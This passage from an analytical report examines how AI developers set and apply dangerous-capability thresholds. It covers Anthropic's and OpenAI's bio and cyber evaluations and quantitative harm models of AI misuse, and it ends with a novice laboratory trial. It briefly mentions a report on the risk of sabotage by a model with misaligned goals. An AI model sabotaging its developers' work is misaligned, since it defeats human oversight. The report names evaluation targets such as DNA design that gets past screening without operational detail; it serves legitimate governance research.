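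Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked respondents whether thresholds are a good idea, and that the survey may have implied they are. Respondents may also have understood the key terms differently. Schuett also co-wrote the Koessler paper, and several survey statements closely follow its proposals. The survey therefore shows how experts reacted to those proposals, not whether they would have suggested them independently.

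### The convenience of vague wording

Developers may also have self-interested reasons for the mixed approach. A phrase such as "significantly help" lets a company decide what counts as significant after it has seen the test results. It also lets the company avoid publishing how many deaths it would accept, a number that would be hard to defend in the press or in court.

Companies have reasons to use this freedom. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI researchers Williams and Freund report that Anthropic said it changed the policy partly because this created an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. The new version requires Anthropic to do less unilaterally and to publish more about risk. But Williams and Freund compare the arrangement to Anthropic "grading its own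 homework", because the company still mostly judges its own progress.

The difficulty of measurement explains only some of the vagueness. A company that can't count the world's terrorist groups has a good excuse for not stating the probability of an attack, but not for failing to define "severe", which requires no forecast. Google's thresholds leave the word undefined. Anthropic gives "catastrophic risk" its "plain meaning" and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. Yet both companies use numbers or close comparisons in their thresholds for AI research, which concern staff costs or the pace of progress. This pattern suggests that the companies are reluctant to put a figure on harm, more than that they are unable to be precise.

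Companies don't always use their discretion to avoid safeguards. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 without being sure that its models required it, and OpenAI later took the stricter reading of its cyber threshold for Astra. Numerical limits wouldn't remove this discretion, because a company could still skew the estimates it compares with the limits. But numerical limits would make the dispute easier to see, since an outsider could challenge a particular assumption.

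Companies can also reply on principle that a private firm has no right to decide how many deaths the public should accept. Caputo and colleagues hold that this decision belongs to public deliberation and governments, and Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate bodies to make it. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in other dangerous industries and weigh it against the technology's benefits, while AI relies mainly on companies to govern themselves.

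Survey participants strongly opposed letting companies alone set thresholds (average score −1.43). They also mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that would include companies, governments, academics and the people affected. Such a panel would take time to set up and agree on a figure. In the meantime, companies release models, and each release exposes the public to some level of risk that the company has judged acceptable. A company could publish that level as a provisional limit that applies until a public body sets another.

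## How a written threshold becomes a test result

Since nobody can test a whole biological attack, a developer's staff test narrower skills that the attack would require, and then someone judges whether the results meet the threshold. Two companies with nearly identically worded thresholds could reach different decisions about the same model if they chose different tests or interpreted the results differently.

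### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations" on every model that its framework covers. These are automated tests of skills that stand in for the capability in the threshold. For each test, the company sets a score in advance, called an "indicative threshold". A model that reaches this score may have reached the capability threshold, but the score alone does not decide whether it has. The framework does not list these scores.

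Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has not crossed the capability threshold. It can also decide that the model has crossed it, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or probing by outside experts. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a score above an indicative threshold does not oblige the group to rate a model High. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation.

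The score a company sets as its indicative threshold determines how many models it investigates in depth. Suppose 2 of its next 20 models would give novices meaningful help with a weapon. A threshold of 40% on some test might flag both of them along with 8 harmless models, so the company would investigate 10. A threshold of 70% might flag one dangerous model and one harmless one, so the company would do eight fewer investigations but miss the other dangerous model.

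In its biological tests, OpenAI asks the model for sensitive information on five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and checks whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. OpenAI also uses biological tests as its indicators for chemical weapons, because biological weapons could do more damage. The tests might therefore miss a model with unusual skill in chemistry and ordinary skill in biology. To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests.

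### One biological threshold, from wording to judgement

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) shows each step from the written threshold to the test result for known weapons. The threshold concerns significant help for people with basic technical training. Anthropic reasons that a weapons project takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, often fails, and has many points at which it could fail. It therefore tests whether the model can complete long, difficult tasks as well as answer single questions.

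For each test, Anthropic sets a benchmark of "notable capability", which works much like OpenAI's indicative threshold. The table compares Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had not released to the general public.

| What the test measures | Notable score | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, first task | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
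| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, second task | Above 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Answering virology questions that include images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | All 10 pathogens, for the lower of two levels of concern | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These results are inconclusive. Opus 4.8 narrowly missed the benchmark on one planning task and passed it on the other. It scored more than twice the experts' average on the virology questions, but so did its predecessor. On the screening test, Mythos Preview did far worse than the weaker model. Anthropic thinks this was mainly because the automatic grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach that Mythos Preview took. If Anthropic had based its decision on that score, the more capable model would have looked harmless.

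The tests also leave out much of the threshold's scenario. None involves a person with basic training or covers deployment. Anthropic ran no expert probing or trials with human participants for Opus 4.8 because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos Preview. It inferred the chemical risk from the biological tests, an organic chemistry test, and experts' earlier findings on Mythos Preview.

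Anthropic's specialists write up the test results, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, makes the final decision. The company concluded that Opus 4.8 could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts substantial time. It applied its strong protections and judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic explains that once it has suitable safeguards in place, it may spend less effort determining whether a model has crossed the threshold, because less depends on the answer. It had also put off improving the tests for known weapons, since it already applies protections to new models at the public frontier by default.

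### Treating a model as over the line

This default began with Claude Opus 4. In May 2025 Anthropic ran ten sets of evaluations on the model, including trials with human participants, expert probing and several of the tests described above. According to its *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the level of help that called for ASL-3 safeguards. It released the model with those safeguards, which include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, and tighter security for the model's weights.

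The decision followed from where the policy put the burden of proof. In October 2024, Anthropic had begun to require "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far" from a threshold, so doubt counted against releasing a model with ordinary protections. If the policy had required proof that a model had crossed the threshold, the same doubt would have allowed that release.

OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. It treated the reasoning version as High capability for biological and chemical weapons, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

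A precautionary designation means that the company cannot show the model to be safely below the threshold and will apply the safeguards for a model above it. The company has not established whether novices would succeed with the model's help or whether anyone is likely to try. If its rule is to add safeguards whenever the chance of being over the threshold exceeds 5%, a model with a 15% chance and a model with a 95% chance get the same designation, although the second is far more likely to be dangerous without safeguards.

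The designation also becomes less informative as models improve. In July 2026 Anthropic treated a new model, Claude Opus 5, as having the capability for known weapons but not for novel ones, the same rating Opus 4 had received fourteen months earlier. Both ratings may be correct, but they don't show how much more help the later model might give. A reader would need the underlying results, or a higher threshold that separated the two models, to learn that.

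### How Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold

The next threshold up was Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which the company wrote in February 2026 for version 3.0 of its policy. By that spring, the wording no longer matched the company's judgement. A model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to create or obtain and then deploy weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

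Anthropic acknowledged in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already passed this threshold if it was read literally, although the risk it was meant to track was absent. A model that searches the literature quickly and catches errors in a protocol would help almost any team of scientists, including one working on a weapon. If it saved that team two months, that could count as significant help, even if the team still did not know how to solve the hardest problems.

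Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, made the test one of substitution. The table sets the two wordings side by side.

| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Stands in for scarce experts, from design to deployment |
| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist |
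| Baseline | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Potential damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Under the four classification questions, the old threshold was mixed and the new one is scenario-based. The new threshold is harder to cross because a model has to do much more for the team, but easier in that the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. A weapon that could do about as much damage as the pandemic now qualifies.

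Anthropic says the change clarifies what it had always meant. It argues that its reasons for finding a model below the old threshold would also show that the model is below the new one. That holds when the reasons concern the model's skill. Anthropic cleared Mythos Preview because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing which hypotheses to pursue, and a model with those weaknesses could hardly replace a leading specialist. The argument would not hold if Anthropic had cleared a model because it could help only with weapons on the scale of COVID-19, since the new threshold's lower severity bar covers those.

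The new wording leaves out one route to harm that the old one covered. Suppose a model raises a team's chance of completing a weapon from 10% to 25% if the team already includes a leading specialist, but makes no difference to a team without one. The model could meet the old threshold because it helps the first team, but it does not meet the new one because it has not replaced anyone. Anthropic concedes that it is uncertain how much Opus 4.8 might speed up weapons work by people who already have the expertise.

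The change is defensible if the scarcity of experts is the main barrier to such weapons, as Anthropic believes. The company cannot use a threshold that nearly every capable model has passed to decide which models need more protection. Anthropic also printed the old and new texts side by side. But Anthropic itself wrote the threshold, decided its literal meaning was wrong, and replaced it while its models were getting closer to the capability it describes. An outsider who had relied on the February text would have expected a different rating.

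### What the new wording left to judgement

The narrower wording did not come with a test of the whole scenario. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used two tests developed with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. In one, the model gets a small set of measurements on RNA sequences, predicts how well other sequences will work, and designs better ones. In the other, the model predicts which altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will assemble properly.

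Anthropic set its first benchmark for the RNA test at the 75th percentile of the 57 human participants, whom Dyno had drawn from leading specialists in machine learning and biology. Opus 4.8 missed the benchmark on design but beat the 90th percentile on prediction. On the virus-shell test, it passed a benchmark that every Claude model from Opus 4.6 onward had also passed.

Anthropic describes both tests as early indicators that measure skills necessary but not sufficient for the danger. The tests concern the design of an agent, while the threshold also covers validation, formulation and dissemination. A model could therefore reach every benchmark and still be unable to guide a team through the later stages.

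Anthropic's final judgement was that Opus 4.8 had not crossed the threshold, mostly because Mythos Preview had not crossed it and Opus 4.8 was weaker overall. On nine general life-science tests, Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on one, tied on one and did worse on seven. It also did better on two weapons-related tests, but Anthropic discounted both and explained why in each case. A month earlier, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new models in detail, had similarly summarised the biology case for Opus 4.7 as Anthropic having been comfortable with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 being weaker.

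Such comparisons save months of work and are reasonable when the later model is weaker in every relevant skill. They are less reliable when it is weaker only on average, since a team making a weapon might need a skill in which it is stronger. Any mistake in assessing the first model also carries over to later ones. Here, Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview under the threshold's old wording, so the comparison also depended on Anthropic's argument that the earlier finding still applied.

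### From named tests to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was more specific about testing. It named placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy and required a safety buffer so that testers would have warning well before a model reached a dangerous capability. The buffer was a factor of six in "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. Within a year, staff had replaced the placeholder tasks with ones they considered better, and the evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

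In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed both departures and a round of evaluations that it had finished three days late. It could identify these lapses because the policy was exact. The revision it published at the same time removed the named tests and the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold requires, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

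As models improved, developers found it harder to argue that they were below a threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, which was then the ability to do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

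In biology, Anthropic had responded to similar doubt by treating Opus 4 as over the threshold. Here it kept to its finding that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but published much the same kind of document that its policy required for a model above it. The policy called for the company to identify the risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, in which it argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Readers could assess that conclusion without first deciding whether the model matched a junior researcher.

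Two weeks later, Anthropic extended this approach to the whole policy in version 3.0. It wrote that it could not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, so it recommends that developers across the industry provide strong arguments. The thresholds remain, but the policy no longer ties them to particular tests or scores. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

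The Opus 4.8 system card gives an example of such an argument for AI research. Anthropic compared the model's overall capability with the trend across earlier models, and described five cases in which it fell short of human researchers by making things up, ignoring a correction or skipping a quick check. These cases are good evidence that the model could not replace the company's research staff at the time, but weaker evidence of how close it was, because human researchers also make mistakes and five examples don't give a rate.

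### What an outsider can check

A fixed test limits what a company can do after it has seen the result. If a framework requires stronger safeguards at a score of 60% and the model scores 63%, the company must add them or openly break its rule. But such a rule can quickly become useless, as the virology questions show. A threshold set at the experts' average would not distinguish Opus 4.8 from any stronger model, so the company would learn nothing from running the test again.

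A company that relies on judgement can adapt to such changes. Anthropic was able to disregard a faulty grading script and give weight to weaknesses in reasoning that its benchmarks did not capture. But outsiders have to trust that it would have been as quick to discount a result that made its model look safe. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal tests that third parties cannot use to verify that a model has crossed a threshold. They warn that a company with weak or unverifiable triggers pressures its competitors to match them.

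In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had made the right decision about that model but that its process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a later one. He judged the decision separately from the process, since a company can reach a correct conclusion by a method that would not have caught an incorrect one. Release announcements tend to treat the two as the same.

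A developer could combine the two approaches by giving fixed tests a limited role. A score above a published mark would require either stronger safeguards or a written explanation of why the result was misleading, while a score below it would not by itself clear the model. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are close to this, but outsiders would need to see the scores, and the Safety Advisory Group's reasons whenever it overrode them. Anthropic gave reasons of this kind for the two results it discounted.

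Publishing the tests themselves is harder. Dyno's sequences and objectives are unpublished, which keeps them out of the models' training data and makes a high score more meaningful, but it also prevents readers from repeating the test. An outside organisation can hold the material, as Dyno did when it graded the RNA designs by the same standard it had used for people. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold, with a shared way of measuring it, that would leave companies free to set stricter ones. If an independent body kept the tests for such a threshold and replaced them as models improved, outsiders could compare developers without seeing the questions.

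## The steps between a capability and a harm

Even a test that settles whether a model has crossed a threshold leaves open how much harm would follow. For any one kind of attack, expected harm is the product of three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that each succeeds × average harm of a success

Suppose criminals try a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, succeed 5% of the time, and take $100,000 from each victim. The expected harm is $5 million a year. If a new AI model raised each of the three numbers by 20%, the expected harm would rise by 73%, to about $8.6 million, because the increases multiply. The model would therefore add about $3.6 million a year in expected harm. Anterola and colleagues cover many kinds of attack by calculating this added harm for each kind and summing the results.

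### What a capability evaluation leaves blank

A capability evaluation mainly informs the second number, and only part of it. The table shows what it can contribute to each term.

| Term | What a capability evaluation can show | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How quickly and cheaply a model does the work, which affects how often one attacker can try | How many people want to attack, and how many of them can get the model |
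| Chance of success | Whether the model can complete some of the stages under test conditions | How real defenders respond, and how well real attackers use the model |
| Harm per success | Whether the model can handle larger or better-defended targets | What victims lose, and how quickly they recover |

The number of attempts can change with capability, since attackers are more likely to try if they expect to succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes.

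Successful attacks on the same kind of target can cause vastly different amounts of harm. A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on the US power grid, summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, defines a catastrophic cyberattack as one that would black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid, so a model that could help someone repeat the worst recorded attack might still be far from enabling a catastrophic one.

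### Why the hardest stage matters most

Most serious attacks have several stages, all of which must succeed. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of getting through a stage for an attacker who has already got through all the earlier ones.

In an invented example, an attack has five stages, with chances of success of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 0.0045, or about one success in 220 attempts. If a model raises the first stage's chance to 1.0, the overall chance rises by about 11%, to 0.005. If it instead raises the third stage's chance to 0.5, the overall chance rises fivefold, to 0.0225.

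The third stage has more room for improvement, which is part of the explanation. The same gain in percentage points also matters more at a harder stage. The table shows the effect of a model adding ten points at one stage while the others stay the same.

| Stage that improves | Change at that stage | Chance of the whole attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.0050 | 11% |
| Second or fourth | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.0054 | 20% |
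| Fifth | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.0068 | 50% |
| Third | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.0090 | 100% |

The same gain in skill can therefore matter a little or a great deal, depending on whether it helps with the bottleneck.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), John Halstead and Luca Righetti of GovAI conclude that the main obstacle to a highly destructive worm is writing an "elite exploit", one that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control, and works on widely used software. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write one, data-destroying worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars in additional damage a year. A developer worried about worms would learn more from a test of that one skill than from an average score across many hacking tasks.

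The product rule can mislead when a stage has more than one route through it. An attacker might get into a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If each route works 30% of the time, independently of the other, an attacker who tries both has a 51% chance of getting in. An assessor who considered only one route would underestimate the risk.

Second, an assessor might measure each stage separately and ignore which groups reach it. Suppose half the groups that try an attack are skilled and get through each of two stages 80% of the time, while the other half get through each 20% of the time. The average success rate across all groups is 50% at each stage, and multiplying the two averages suggests that 25% of groups complete both. The true figure is 34%, because most groups that reach the second stage are skilled.

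### Murray and colleagues' six steps

Nobody has records for most of these numbers, so an assessor has to combine scattered data with judgement. Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, propose six steps for doing so:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a method. Standard lists of these yield 560 combinations for cyberattacks, so the team keeps a small set that is plausible and representative, with some novel cases.
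2. Break each scenario into numbers that someone can estimate: attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, from past incidents, statistics and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. In practice these are benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap to run on every new model.
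5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the scenario's total yearly harm.

In the fifth step, the experts estimate what a model's test score implies about real attacks. For each benchmark task, they suppose it is the hardest a model can reliably solve, then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to write a certain kind of malicious software. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They then discuss their answers as a group and estimate again.

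In the last step, a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and calculates the harm. It repeats this many times across all the experts. An assessor can use the resulting spread of possible totals to estimate the chance that yearly damage exceeds, say, $1 billion. A developer or regulator could compare that chance directly with a harm-based threshold.

The calculation uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that an assessor can update as evidence arrives. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend the same tool in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They argue that many existing cyber thresholds rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about attacks.

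Murray and colleagues prefer numerical estimates to words such as "significantly" partly because numerical estimates are easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the usual yearly losses and losses don't change, its makers have to look for the mistake.

### What happened when experts supplied the numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had linked a benchmark to only one step of a single attack.

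The full method takes a lot of work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. That scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had up to 50 estimates to make in each of two rounds. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security experts.

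Human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities in the scenario that both assessed, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. When the factors were multiplied, the humans' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The humans also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, and capability evaluations mostly don't measure those quantities.

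The estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which may partly explain the reductions. A narrower range leaves out rare, very large losses and so lowers the average.

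No single factor explained the increases across all nine scenarios. In some, AI mainly increased the number of attackers or the damage they did, so a developer that measured only their chance of success would have missed much of the effect.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The method also has limitations that better estimates would not fix. It estimates the total risk from each scenario but not from the model as a whole, because scenarios detailed enough to estimate are too narrow to cover everything. It probably understates the risk of rare disasters. If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, every scenario that relies on the test will understate the risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that researchers have done little to establish when expert estimates are suitable for frontier AI and what limits those estimates have.

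### A yearly figure for cyberattacks

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used the same basic structure to estimate how much harm from cybercrime a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. Their central estimate was $67.9 billion a year.

The baseline of $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). The estimate combines surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures for security spending, and its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime, and the FBI's figure does not cover the whole world.

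Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, grouped into five tiers by the attacker's skill. For password theft by phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, for a total loss of $80 billion a year. They then assumed that AI would add 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these would succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

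This calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 80 million attempts from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion. The result therefore depends heavily on whether existing criminals also use the model.

About $49.7 billion of the total, or 73%, comes from the two least skilled tiers, through phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware attacks on small businesses. The three more skilled tiers account for the other $18.3 billion, nearly all of it from attacks on large companies.

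The main capability evaluation affects only the part of the estimate that covers those attacks on large companies. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, so Anterola and colleagues set the success rate for the extra attacks at 60%. With 2 completions in 10, the total would be $55.9 billion, and with none it would be $49.9 billion, nearly three quarters of the current estimate.

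The 60% figure is also a doubtful measure of real attacks. Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for each stage of such an attack, mostly borrowed from Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, and got 8.4%. They left the discrepancy as an open question and used the 60% from the test. With 8.4%, attacks on large companies would add about $2.5 billion rather than $18 billion, and the total would fall to about $52 billion.

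The headline figure also leaves out any benefit to defenders from AI, which they can use to find flaws, filter malicious email and respond to break-ins. Anterola and colleagues think such defences are most mature against the low-skilled attacks that account for most of their total. The total would be $43.1 billion if defensive gains cancelled half the added harm from those attacks, and $30.7 billion if they cancelled three quarters. If they cancelled all of it, the $18.3 billion from more skilled attackers would remain.

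### How the release condition changes the figure

A model can add to the harm only if an attacker gets access to it. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the harm under public access by an exposure factor for each release condition. The table gives their results for the $500 billion baseline.

| Release condition | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | $67.9 billion |
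| Public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Downloadable weights have twice the exposure of a public service because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. For the other conditions, Anterola and colleagues calculate exposure by multiplying four fractions and adding an allowance for leakage. The fractions represent how many attackers get access, how much of the model's capability they can use, how much work they can do with it, and how much of their activity escapes detection.

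In a hypothetical case, 10% of attackers get access, they can use half of the model's capability and do half as much work, and 40% of their activity escapes detection. Multiplying these figures gives 1% of public exposure. If leaks, such as theft of the model, add another percentage point, total exposure doubles to 2%. A company with excellent filters could therefore still have too much exposure because of poor security.

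Vetting also changes which attackers cause most of the added harm. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting excludes nearly all low-skilled criminals but that a state's agents can often pose as legitimate customers. Low-skilled attackers cause 73% of the added harm under public access but, by the same figures, less than half of what remains under vetted access. A company that used the public-access figures to choose safeguards for vetted access might focus on the wrong attackers.

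To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. A limit of $500 million would require cutting exposure to about 0.7%. Anterola and colleagues treat these as targets for auditors to check, since nobody has shown that any existing system of safeguards achieves them.

### How much weight the cyber figure can bear

All the numbers for kinds of attack, added attempts and release conditions are the authors' own starting assumptions. They chose the ten kinds of attack and their sizes to add up to $500 billion, so the large share from low-skilled attackers is partly a result of how they divided the baseline. They cited no source for the exposure factors and used single values throughout, without the ranges and repeated draws that Murray and colleagues recommend.

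The $1 billion limit comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk, which applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total across millions of incidents. Five million frauds of $10,000 each would total $50 billion, yet none would come close to meeting the legal definition. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

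The $1 billion reference point is also very low for a yearly total, at 0.2% of the estimated baseline. Any tool that made cybercrime slightly more productive would exceed it. Lukosiute and colleagues ask whether the threshold should instead be a 10% increase in cybercrime, or a doubling. The central estimate for public access would exceed a 10% threshold, or $50 billion, but a 50% defensive gain against low-skilled attacks would bring it below that level. Even without that gain, the central estimate would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

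Even with the lowest baseline, $100 billion, the added harm under public access is $13.6 billion, well above the $1 billion reference point. This result depends on the other assumptions being roughly right, but no single correction described here would reverse it. The estimate for vetted users is less secure, because it is below $1 billion only if vetting works about as well as the paper assumes. The paper's proposed common minimum threshold for cyber capability does not depend on any of these dollar figures.

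### Why the same method gave no biological figure

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological attacks but did not estimate expected deaths. Cybersecurity researchers can compare their assumptions with breach reports, surveys and simulated attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no record of how many people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people the successful ones kill. Experts can estimate each term in the formula, but nobody can check their estimates against outcomes.

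Test results are also harder to interpret. Some barriers to a biological attack are informational, such as finding and understanding technical knowledge. Others are physical or depend on skills that people learn by doing the work. Language models mainly lower the informational barriers, and most tests measure help with those. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole chain of stages, is still hard enough to distinguish between new models, and has been validated by more than one organisation.

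Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 50% chance of overcoming the informational barriers and a 2% chance of then overcoming the physical ones. Its overall chance is the product of the two, 1%. A model that helped only with information could raise that to 2% at most, however well it scored on tests of knowledge. Raising the chance of overcoming the physical barriers by just four percentage points, from 2% to 6%, would triple the overall chance to 3%.

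This limit may not last. Anterola and colleagues point to laboratory automation and AI design tools, which could turn some physical problems into informational ones. Physical barriers also protect less when there is more than one way around them. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a model is harmless because it helps only with information, but neither point provides a number for the formula.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk for a narrower scenario, in which an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. He assumed a future AI system would enable an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help with planning. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000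 expected deaths a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion.

A laboratory study doesn't measure how many people would try, how many of them the authorities would stop, or how many people would die. Righetti had to estimate these numbers from historical cases, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and a forecasting survey. He also assumed that people without a biology doctorate would be twice as likely to try if they had the system's help, which even a perfect measurement of the ten-point gain could not have tested.

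Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed his report and gave their own estimates. Their median was about 8,000 expected deaths a year with the AI system, compared with his 14,000. Without the system, his estimate and their median were both about 2,000. This is some evidence that his assumptions are not unusual, but it is weaker than independent estimates would have been because the reviewers had seen his reasoning.

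Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with the system is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. If a company set its limit at 10,000 a year, his central estimate would be above the limit and the reviewers' would be below it, but both ranges would extend far above and below the limit.

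## What trials and incidents show about capability and harm

Researchers can check some of the assumptions behind estimates of harm against controlled trials and records of real attacks. Trials measure how much a model helps people with a set task, while incident records show what attackers do with the models they have. Nearly all the evidence for biology comes from trials, but cyberattacks are common enough to observe directly.

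### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

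The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Measures of partial progress favoured the AI group. Its members did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range from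 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after so few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect at the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is still good evidence against a very large effect.

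In his bioterrorism estimate, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had assumed that a future AI system would enable an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus. If 6.6% is the true success rate without AI, the upper end of the trial's interval implies a rate of about 17% with AI, a gain of roughly ten percentage points. The trial therefore cannot quite rule out that the models of mid-2025 already gave as much help as he expected from a later one, although its best estimate is that they gave none.

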